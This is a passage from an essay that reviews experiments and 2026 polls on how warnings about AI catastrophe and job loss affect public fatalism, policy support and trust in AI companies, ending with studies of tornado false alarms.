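Climate change is a closer comparison, because one person can do little about it. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They collected the data between July 2022 and July 2023, according to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*. One message aimed to arouse negative emotions about the climate. A comparison group read a passage from a literary text instead.

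Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes on scales from 0 to 100. They also said whether they would use social media to share a fact about cutting emissions. Finally, they could volunteer for the tedious task of searching pages of numbers for particular combinations of digits. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant finished, up to eight.

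| Outcome | What the gloomy message did |
|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Less than the best intervention, which added 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policy | No noticeable harm, and less than the best intervention, which added 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share the fact | Increased it by 12.1%, more than any other intervention |
| Tree planting | Appeared to reduce it |

The increase in sharing is well established, with a 94% chance that the true figure lies between 9.8% and 14.6%. People were sharing the fact that giving up meat and dairy at two out of three meals could cut food-related emissions by 60%. The gloomy message therefore made people more willing to pass on advice others could act on, and didn't just spread alarm.

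The gloomy message may have reduced tree planting because it discouraged people, or because they were tired of the survey by the time they reached the tree-planting task. Tree planting also fell after interventions that invited people to work together, asked them to write a letter to a member of a future generation, or made climate change feel closer to home. The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest to complete. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each intervention took, some of the reductions remained, but five other interventions now appeared to increase tree planting.

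Participants' belief in climate change averaged about 86 out of 100 without any intervention, which left little room for messages to raise it. But many people have no settled view of whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so a single message might change their beliefs more.

### Articles and talks about AI catastrophe

Johanna Roniger tested this for her master's dissertation at Oxford, after ChatGPT came out. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control. One described only the dangers. Another was hopeful and described promising efforts to reduce them, and the third began with fear and ended with hope.

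The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. Among people who read the fear article, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% in the control group. The fear article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Feelings of fear increased support for the pause, while feelings of hope reduced it.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI compared with the control group. Average support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were too small to rule out chance. People were more likely to support regulation if they felt more afraid, and also if they thought it would work. The hope article did more to convince readers that regulation would work, and it was more credible to its readers than the fear article was to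 its own. These results fit the extended parallel process model, in which a threat leads people to act when they believe the response will be effective.

Readers of the fear article and readers of the hope article were both slightly more likely than the control group to say that they would look for more information and start a conversation about AI risks in the next six months. Roniger found no sign that the fear article made its readers give up.

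These results count against the simplest version of the fatalism argument, but less than they seem to. The fear article left out any remedy, but someone who finished it with no idea what to do could then find one in the survey question about whether the government should create an agency. People who read a frightening news story outside a survey aren't usually shown a list of policies afterward.

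Roniger writes that she tested too many things in her dissertation without solid hypotheses, had trouble choosing the right statistical methods, and had only a summer to do the work. A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns the public about AI, pointed out that she used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

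A live audience can spend longer on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what an audience thought before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes.

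About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%. That exaggerates the change, because people answered in broad bands. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers' estimates rose the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

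The share of the audience who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, so people did not conclude that nothing could be done. A high answer to the question about extinction doesn't show fatalism either, because the question asked people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Someone could answer 95% and still believe that a ban would bring the figure close to zero.

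The audience chose to attend a talk about the risk that everyone might die, and there was no control group. Some people may have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted, and the speaker was one of the two researchers. The event shows that a frightening talk can leave interested people more convinced and still keen on action, but it provides very little evidence about people who would never have attended.

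### When extinction has to compete

Trippenbach and colleagues reported the most discouraging result for people who warn about extinction, with existential risk ranking last among six message themes. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans using three short messages for each theme. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children did well. Existential risk ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24, higher than it did overall.

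The method forces people to choose, which prevents them from rating everything highly. But it also means that some theme has to come last, even if all six would get people to act. Suppose that 8% of people who heard messages about jobs wrote to a representative, compared with 5% of those who heard messages about extinction and 2% of those who heard no message. Extinction would rank below jobs even though it more than doubled the number of letters. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include a group that saw no message, so they can't tell this case from one in which the extinction messages had no effect or did harm.

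The study also tested only three messages per theme. One of the mental health messages ("AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore") did badly enough to lower the whole theme's score. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero, meaning people chose its messages as the best about as often as the worst. One or two weak sentences could have lowered extinction's score in the same way. The researchers also work for organisations that want public pressure for AI regulation, and their advice about how to get it matches their results. It would help if somebody else repeated the study, though this isn't a reason to distrust the ranking.

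Their focus groups complicate the recommendation to talk about jobs. People cared a great deal about losing work to AI, but they rarely thought of it as something to take political action about, and many felt it was up to them to retrain. A topic can be familiar, worrying and easy to imagine without people seeing it as something politics could change.

### Warnings about lost jobs

Two larger experiments directly tested warnings about jobs rather than extinction. A forecast of mass unemployment is also frightening, and individuals have just as little power to prevent it.

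In March 2024 Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults for *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, with a different year for each group. A control group saw no date. Participants then said when they expected automation to take their own and other people's jobs, how worried they were, and whether they supported policies such as limits on automation.

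UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the forecasts as a group made people modestly more worried. Only the 2060 forecast raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount on its own, possibly because people found it easier to believe than a forecast of upheaval within two years. Support for policies hardly changed. Menon and Zhang concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn".

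This result counts against the idea that bringing a danger closer makes people demand action. But it isn't evidence of despair, because people who had lost hope would presumably have been more worried than the control group. The forecasts mostly failed at an earlier stage, because people didn't take them to heart.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came closest to measuring political action. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictional politician about the economic effects of AI and automation. The pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. A control group read nothing. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would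 sign one of three real Change.org petitions.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 64% | 45% |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No clear change |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |

The optimistic and balanced statements produced the reduction in mobilisation that the paper's subtitle attributes to politicising AI. The pessimistic statement increased demand for government action and left willingness to sign roughly unchanged, with an estimated rise of 0.8 points and a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. A large discouraging effect is therefore unlikely. People aged over 65 became nearly 7 points more willing to sign after the pessimistic statement, but with so many subgroups, one was likely to stand out by chance.

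At the end of the survey, participants could follow a link and actually sign. About 43% of the whole sample had said they would, but about 3% did. Battiston and colleagues could not connect the signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether the pessimistic statement produced more signatures. Because so few people followed through, experiments that only ask people whether they would sign may greatly overstate how many will.

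The effects on opinion also faded. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in how much they wanted politicians to intervene. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed, which may have made people forget the made-up speech.

### Why the results differ

Set side by side, the studies disagree less than their headlines do.

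| Study | Participants | Frightening message | Nearest thing to action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 27,372 in 248 samples | Mostly health warnings | Behaviour, pooled with attitudes and intentions | 0.29 standard deviations higher |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | 59,440 in 63 countries | Gloomy climate message | Working to plant trees | Apparently lower, perhaps for lack of time |
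| Roniger | 1,200 Americans | Article on AI catastrophe | Intention to read and talk about the risks | Slightly higher |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard talk | Talk on extinction | Calling the risk a global priority | Higher, with no control group |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Short messages on six themes | Choosing the most compelling message | Extinction last |
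| Menon and Zhang | 2,440 Americans | Forecasts of lost jobs | Support for policies | Hardly any change |
| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 in three countries | Politician's warning about jobs | Willingness to sign a petition | No clear change |

Much of the variation in results comes from what the researchers measured. Frightening messages tend to work well when the response takes little effort, such as rating a risk, agreeing that politicians should intervene or offering to share a post, and less well as the response becomes more demanding. The same gloomy climate message increased sharing more than any other message tested but reduced tree planting, so an experiment that measured only one of those outcomes would have been misleading.

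People's reactions also depend on whether they can see a response that would help. Health messages recommend one, and the pessimistic politician in the Battiston experiment promised to protect workers. Roniger's fear article offered no response, but her questions offered regulation and a pause. No experiment in the table gave people a warning about AI and then observed what they did without prompting, although that is how most people come across such warnings.

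Like Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, these AI studies didn't test repeated exposure and can't show whether repetition wears people down or makes the danger more believable. Even the control groups had heard about AI beforehand, so the experiments measure the effect of one more warning on people who have already had several.

The date of a study matters because a warning is easier to believe once something has gone wrong. In summer 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted moment by moment to a script about AI risk. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that the first version, in late July, relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By August the details of the attack on Hugging Face had come out,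 and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer came across as scaremongering.

Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, and focus groups are too small to measure an effect. Still, the finding agrees with Roniger's on credibility and with the weak response to the 2026 forecast in the Menon and Zhang experiment. If people rejected extreme warnings in 2024 because they seemed far-fetched, the results from that year may underestimate how strongly people would react now. They may underestimate despair as well as action, since people have to believe a warning before it can discourage them.

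Participants in the first round supported all six policies that Engagious described, such as mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. At least for these policies, support may not depend on fear of extinction.

### Feeling powerless about AI

Pew Research Center (2025) found that 57% of Americans felt they had little or no control over "whether AI is used in their lives" (*AI in Americans’ lives*). This is not a direct test of fatalism, because the question did not cover whether AI will turn out well or badly, or whether anyone can influence that.

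People can easily have little control over AI in their own lives without being fatalistic about its dangers, or the reverse. An office worker whose employer has put AI into all its software has no say in whether she uses it, but she may still expect Congress to prevent a disaster. A retired engineer who has never touched a chatbot has plenty of control over AI in his own life, but he may be certain that superintelligence will kill him. Answers to Pew's question would place the office worker among the powerless but not the engineer, even though he is the fatalist.

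Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* also found that about six in ten Americans would like more control over AI in their own lives. These people may have given up hope of getting more control, but they don't seem indifferent. In the same survey, 73% were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday activities, so some of the 57% probably don't mind their lack of control very much.

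A question about fatalism would have to mention the outcome. For example, a pollster could ask people whether they agree that "whatever governments, companies or the public do, what happens with advanced AI is already settled". Asking the same people before and after a major warning would show whether the warning had changed their answers. Among the AI experiments, Roniger's question about whether regulation would be effective comes closest to measuring fatalism.

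### The missing experiment

An experiment could settle more of the argument by varying the warning and the remedy separately. Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups. The first would read a warning that AI might cause human extinction, and the second would read the same warning along with something to do about it. The third would read only about the action, and the fourth would read an article on an unrelated subject. Nobody has a tested remedy for extinction, so the researchers would have to use a plan, such as writing to a legislator in support of an international agreement, and include reasons to think it could succeed.

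The researchers could measure what people did afterward by giving everyone a personal link to a page for contacting their legislators about any subject, then counting how many used it within a month to write about AI. The figures below are invented.

| | No action suggested | Action suggested |
|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | 2% | 3% |
| **Warning** | 1% | 5% |

In this example, the warning alone halves the share of people who write, from 2% to 1%, as the strong version of the fatalism argument predicts. When people also have something to do, the warning raises the share from 3% to 5%. If the warning alone instead raised the share from 2% to 2.5%, only the weak version would be right. Hinton and Hubinger would then have done some good by speaking without a remedy, but less than they could have done with one.

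Because these percentages are so small, the researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group, or a little over 9,000 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%. For a fall from 2% to 1.5%, they would need nearly 11,000 per group, or about 43,000 altogether, which is almost four times the size of the Battiston experiment but smaller than the climate study. Personal links would help because people would not have to come back for a second survey, which those who had given up on the subject would be the least likely to do.

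The researchers would also need several versions of each article, so that the results didn't depend on one piece of writing. They should ask the question about fatalism too, because if fewer people wrote to their legislators after reading the warning, the answers would help show whether readers had lost hope or had just found the article annoying. A few weeks later, they could offer participants a choice of articles on different subjects, including one about AI, to see whether people who had read the warning avoided that one.

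Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, registered a trial with 10,000 Americans, planned to run until January 2027. Some participants receive scientific projections of the damage from climate change, and others receive those projections together with forecasts of economic and population growth. The researchers predicted that the damage projections alone would increase support for moderate measures but not for drastic ones. Participants also decide whether to keep a cash bonus or spend it on reducing emissions, and they are given a follow-up survey. The trial will test whether bad news about the climate changes what people do with their own money, but not whether offering them a remedy would make a difference.

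## Do warnings raise or lower trust in those who give them?

A frightening warning can also change what people think of the person who gives it. On 15 August 2026, about three weeks before Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei denied on X that his warnings had turned the public against AI. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he blamed decades-old suspicion of companies and governments. Amodei thought people would dismiss an advertisement saying that AI will cure cancer, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". Until then, he argued, honesty about the risks harms a company's credibility no more than avoiding the subject does, and may improve it.

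### When bad news makes a speaker more believable

Psychologists call admitting a damaging fact before an opponent can reveal it "stealing thunder". Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle tested this on mock jurors in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993). Jurors were less inclined to think a defendant guilty when his own lawyer brought up his criminal record than when the prosecutor did. People expect speakers to hide whatever hurts their own side, so they take an admission as a sign of honesty. A company that warns of its own product's dangers might gain credibility in the same way.

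But this works only if listeners don't see the admission as a tactic. In *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (2003), Dolnik, Case and Williams had the opposing lawyer tell jurors that the defence had used the admission as a tactic, and the admission then stopped helping the defence. Critics who call AI companies' warnings marketing make a similar accusation.

Petersen, Bor and colleagues ran a much larger test, on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, and published it in the journal PNAS in 2021. They described a Covid-19 vaccine in vague, reassuring terms to some people and gave others specific facts about it, either good or bad. People who read about the drawbacks were less willing to accept the vaccine, but they trusted the health authorities more. The vague description lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy theories, without making people more willing to get vaccinated.

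This result shows that opinion of a product and trust in the people who describe it can move in opposite directions. If polls find that Americans like AI less after a month of warnings, the people who gave the warnings may still have gained credibility. The comparison with Amodei is imperfect, though, because health authorities do not make billions from selling the vaccines they recommend.

People who warn about AI also have to admit how little they know. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether such admissions reduce trust. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, a total of 5,780 participants read facts with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of the drop came from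 verbal statements, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower, while numerical ranges reduced trust very little.

Hubinger could therefore probably have given a range, and explained that it was a guess, without losing much credibility. The experiments can't show this directly, because they concerned measured quantities such as unemployment. Nobody has measured the chance of extinction, and readers might take a range as a sign that somebody has.

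### Warning of a danger while building it

Amodei's warning differs from a lawyer's admission of a client's old conviction because it concerns a danger that his company is still helping to create. People who hear him say that the company's technology could cause a catastrophe, and then see it release a more powerful version, may conclude that he is lying or reckless. More generous listeners may accept that competition leaves him little choice, but even they have learned that the company can't be relied on to stop.

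Some people extend this argument to science as a whole. The people building AI are scientists, and many of them say publicly that their work might kill everyone. If the public comes to see scientists as willing to risk other people's lives, it may also stop listening to scientists who study vaccines or the climate.

The history of other technologies gives this argument only limited support. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* describes how genetically modified food lost public confidence. The share of Americans who considered it safe fell from 37% in 2014 to 27% by 2020, although about 88% of scientists in one survey considered it safe. Confidence in vaccines has fallen too, and many sceptics believe that companies put profit first and conceal side effects. These sceptics distrust experts because they suspect them of hiding dangers, so their distrust gives experts little reason to say less about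 dangers.

Biologists warned publicly about genetic engineering in the 1970s and paused some of their experiments while they worked out safety rules. Public confidence in biotechnology was still high in the early 1990s. Their example suggests that a warning damages trust less when the speaker visibly acts on it.

### Trust was low before September

Many Americans distrusted the government to regulate AI, and companies to develop it responsibly, well before the warnings of September 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). About six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, which began four days later,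 found that 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one (Fortune, 2026).

The polling company Morning Consult continuously tracks net trust in AI brands, which is the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) shows that the average for ten brands rose to about 12 points in October 2025 and then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. In a separate survey of 1,048 adults on 6 May, 36% said they did not trust AI at all, up from 27% the previous August.

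That survey also suggests that AI companies have earned little credit for candour. Only 13% agreed that the companies were upfront about the limitations and risks of their products, while 33% agreed that they dismissed or played down legitimate concerns. The heads of three leading companies had signed the extinction statement three years earlier. Either most people never heard about it, or they did not count it as being upfront. They may have wanted the companies to talk about more ordinary problems, such as chatbots that make things up.

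### The polls after the warnings

The first major poll on the subject Coxon and Amodei discussed, by Public First for *Politico*, began five days after Coxon's thread. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% saw such warnings as marketing.

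CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which draws on a YouGov survey, reports that the public wants slower AI development but thinks the United States must stay ahead of China. Most people wanted companies and government to share responsibility for managing AI, and they tended not to believe that companies would manage it responsibly on their own.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Just 3% had a lot. Two later polls, both in October, also covered government. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on the one by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on the other, by Ipsos for ABC News and *The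 Washington Post*.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults asked | Result on trust, pace or regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | 48% would pause development, 31% would continue |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | Most would slow AI down, and very few would stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 | 73% worry that companies do too little to prevent serious harm |
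| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | National sample | 86% would require independent safety standards, even if AI slows down |
| AP-NORC | Reported 8 October | National sample | 64% say AI is developing too fast |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | About two-thirds say the government does too little to regulate AI |

The most useful evidence would come from polls that asked the same question before and after the warnings. Reuters/Ipsos did this with a question about AI's effect on society. The Straits Times reported that the share who called the effect negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since pollsters first asked the question in March. But the September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin for the change is roughly 3 × √2, or about 4 points, so the rise may be chance.

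Quinnipiac also asked in both March and September whether people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, 53% did, which Quinnipiac described as "little changed" from March. Both questions measure opinion of AI, not trust in the people who warn about it, just as opinion of the vaccine in the vaccine experiment was separate from trust in the health authorities.

### How the wording changes the answer

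In autumn 2026, a newspaper could have cited one respectable poll to report that nearly three-quarters of Americans fear extinction by AI, or another to report that only a third do.

| What pollsters asked about | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whether future AI could potentially threaten human survival (Quinnipiac, September) | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| | Very concerned | 38% |
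| The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Politico, September) | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
| | Significant or almost certain | 37% |
| The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI (ABC/Post/Ipsos, October) | High | 33% |
| Whether there is a real risk that AI companies' products will end civilisation (Morning Consult, May) | Agree | 20% |

Counting only the strongest answers removes most of the gap between the autumn polls, leaving figures of 38%, 37% and 33%. These suggest that about a third of Americans take the risk of extinction very seriously. Another quarter to a third give it some weight. The words "could potentially" in Quinnipiac's question also make it easy to agree, since people can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely.

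Landymore (2026) based the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* on the Politico poll. There is a majority only if you count the 26% of respondents who called the risk moderate, and few people who are terrified of something would describe it that way.

Morning Consult's 20% is harder to compare with the other polls' results because it predates the summer's security incidents and its statement blamed existing companies' products, while the other polls asked about AI in general. The rise from 20% to 33% is therefore poor evidence that the warnings changed anyone's mind.

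Questions about slowing down show the same problem. Politico offered a choice between pausing, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing to build more advanced systems for their benefits. It had no option for people who wanted slower development, and 22% said they didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose slowing down, while 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Many who supported a pause in the Politico poll would probably have preferred slowing down.

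Pew found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found 64% in October, but the two polls can't show whether opinion changed, so they don't prove that the warnings had no effect. In Pew's poll, 16% said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers of "too fast", "about right" and "too slow" account for 99% of its sample. Without the unsure group, Pew's figure would be 75% (63 out of 84). That doesn't mean concern fell from 75% to 64%, because unsure people who have to choose may well say "about right".

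### Other reasons for opinion to change

Even if every pollster had asked identical questions in August and October, the results would not have isolated the effect of the warnings. Details of the Hugging Face attack were still coming out in September, and the warnings often cited it, so someone who became worried may have been responding to Amodei, to the attack, or to Amodei's account of the attack. Engagious's focus groups suggest that the attack itself was more persuasive, at least to conservatives.

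Many people have more immediate reasons to dislike AI. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. When he talked about robots killing everybody, he mentioned *The Terminator*, not the head of an AI company. He added that he could not control where AI was going.

Data centres have caused local disputes over electricity, water and noise. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reports that opposition and other obstacles blocked or delayed 48 projects worth over $150 billion in 2025. In Missouri, voters removed half of a city council over one data centre project. By October, 66% of Americans opposed building new data centres in the country and 72% opposed one in their own community. Candidates in the congressional elections due on 3 November were discussing data centres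 while Amodei was warning of catastrophe.

Party politics also affects trust in AI companies. In Morning Consult's tracking, Democrats' average trust in AI brands fell from above 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. Both groups could hear the same warnings from the same executives, so something else must explain much of the difference. One likely reason is President Trump's support for the industry, which Axios (2026) suggests may reassure some Republicans.

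International comparisons also suggest that warnings have no simple effect on trust. In the year to April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT fell by 1.4 points in the United States but rose by 4.6 in Britain, where people can read the same warnings in the same language. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of Britons still have an unfavourable view of AI companies. The figure is 34% among people who use AI daily and 76% among people who never use it. Using AI may improve people's opinion of the companies, but people who dislike the companies may also avoid AI.

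A daily record of trust, like Morning Consult's, would be better evidence of the warnings' effect than a comparison between the 69% of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown and the 31% who hadn't. Those two groups almost certainly differed beforehand, since people who follow AI news are more likely to use AI or to worry about it. If the daily record showed that trust in Anthropic had been steady for weeks and then jumped or fell within a few days of 8 September, while trust in other technology companies stayed the same, the warnings would be the likely cause.

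### Is the company that warns most trusted more?

Anthropic should be more trusted than its rivals if warnings raise trust, and less trusted if they lower it. OpenAI is an imperfect comparison because Altman has also warned about extinction, but Anthropic has made the danger a much larger part of its public identity.

In May 2026, Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in the United States. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a consultancy's release, reports a survey of 1,566 registered voters from the same month. All eight technology executives in it had more critics than admirers, but Anthropic's Amodei did better than OpenAI's Altman. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) describes an August survey by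 CNBC and Generation Lab of people aged 18 to 34, but in that one more people distrusted Amodei than Altman.

| Measure | Anthropic or Amodei | OpenAI or Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris reputation rank, May | 15th | 68th |
| Morning Consult, trust minus distrust, March and April | +8 | +9 |
| Veleonis, favourable minus unfavourable views of the chief executive, May | −33 | −51 |
| CNBC/Generation Lab, aged 18 to 34, don't trust him to act responsibly with AI, August | Over 75% | About 70% |

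Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly the same net trust in Morning Consult's figures, but far fewer adults had an opinion of Anthropic. About 17% of adults trusted Anthropic, 9% distrusted it and 73% had no opinion. For OpenAI, 32% trusted it, 23% distrusted it and 44% had no opinion. Among people who had an opinion of each company, 65% trusted Anthropic and 58% trusted OpenAI.

But the people who have an opinion of Anthropic are not typical. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, surveyed 2,187 registered voters in March and found that 47% had heard of Anthropic, compared with 74% for OpenAI. Only 1.8% claimed to have heard of Moros, a company the researchers invented, so few people were bluffing. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, and people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely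 than those with a high school education or less.

Most of these voters answered soon after Anthropic clashed with Hegseth's department over military uses of Claude, a dispute that put a $200 million contract at risk. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that nearly half of voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. The dispute may have improved the company's reputation more than any warning about superintelligence did, especially among Democrats.

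Young people may distrust Amodei because he once predicted that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs, a threat that matters most to people starting their careers. Some may also distrust him simply because they have never heard of him. These figures don't show whether warnings help or hurt a company, and all of them predate September.

Asked which of eight large companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% of voters in the Veleonis survey chose none or were unsure. Google led with 10%.

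### Believing the warning but not the warner

Many Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies but share the fears those leaders voice. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in these leaders. At least 47% of Americans therefore held both views (73 + 74 − 100 = 47).

Some of these people may have learned about the danger from other sources. Others may believe the executives on this subject because the warning is an admission, but still not trust them on other matters. The Politico question about sincerity doesn't separate these groups. A person can think that Amodei believes his warnings but is wrong.

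People can lose confidence in a company because they believe what it says. When Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, a reader who had assumed it did should have become less confident in Anthropic. A pollster would record this as a fall in trust, even though the reader believed Hubinger.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't, so more trust is a poor goal. By that standard, a company's warning is good for trust if it brings people's confidence in the company closer to what its conduct justifies. A company that says it may not be able to control its future products gives people good reason to want someone else to check them. That makes it sensible to support independent safety standards, as 86% of Americans do, whatever they think of Amodei.

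Distrust does more harm when it spreads to the people who would check whether AI is safe. In the Veleonis survey, 58% of voters wanted more federal regulation of AI, but 83% did not trust Congress to regulate it responsibly. So far this hasn't stopped people from asking for rules. It could become a serious problem once rules exist, because government inspectors will need the public to believe them when they find a model safe or dangerous. The fall in confidence in vaccines shows how hard it can be to convince the public even when the evidence is good.

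## What false alarms do to later warnings

False alarms, or warnings of harms that do not occur, can also reduce trust in people who warn about AI. In late 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, said AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because companies kept releasing new systems and the world did not end. False alarms would matter most if the danger were real but arrived later than forecast, because voters and officials might stop listening just as the risk became acute.

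### Tornado warnings

The best evidence comes from weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent and each one is checked. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. This share, called the false-alarm ratio, varies by location.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used that variation to look for a cry-wolf effect in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, controlling for differences such as storm strength. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

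Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, so they had to infer that people in those areas were ignoring warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people directly in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), surveying 804 residents within a month of a tornado warning in their county. The odds that a resident had taken shelter were about 39% lower where the county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher.

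Most residents underestimated how often false alarms occurred. Nearly 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the true ratio in most areas was above 50%, and their ratings did not predict whether they took shelter. It is hard to see how a ratio that people don't perceive could change what they do. False alarms may affect people who don't keep count of them, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes people less likely to shelter. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result.

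A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Participants guessed on average that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, but the true figure in their counties averaged nearly 88%. Neither the true false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether they had taken precautions. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, possibly because people who shelter every time notice more often when nothing happens. Participants mostly reported feeling relieved and grateful after a false alarm. About 58% said it would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 44% said they would be more critical of them.

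The second study makes it less likely that false alarms have a large effect on everyone, but it doesn't refute the first. Its participants had to remember what they did during a past tornado, and about 30% of them lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false, which left less variation to analyse.

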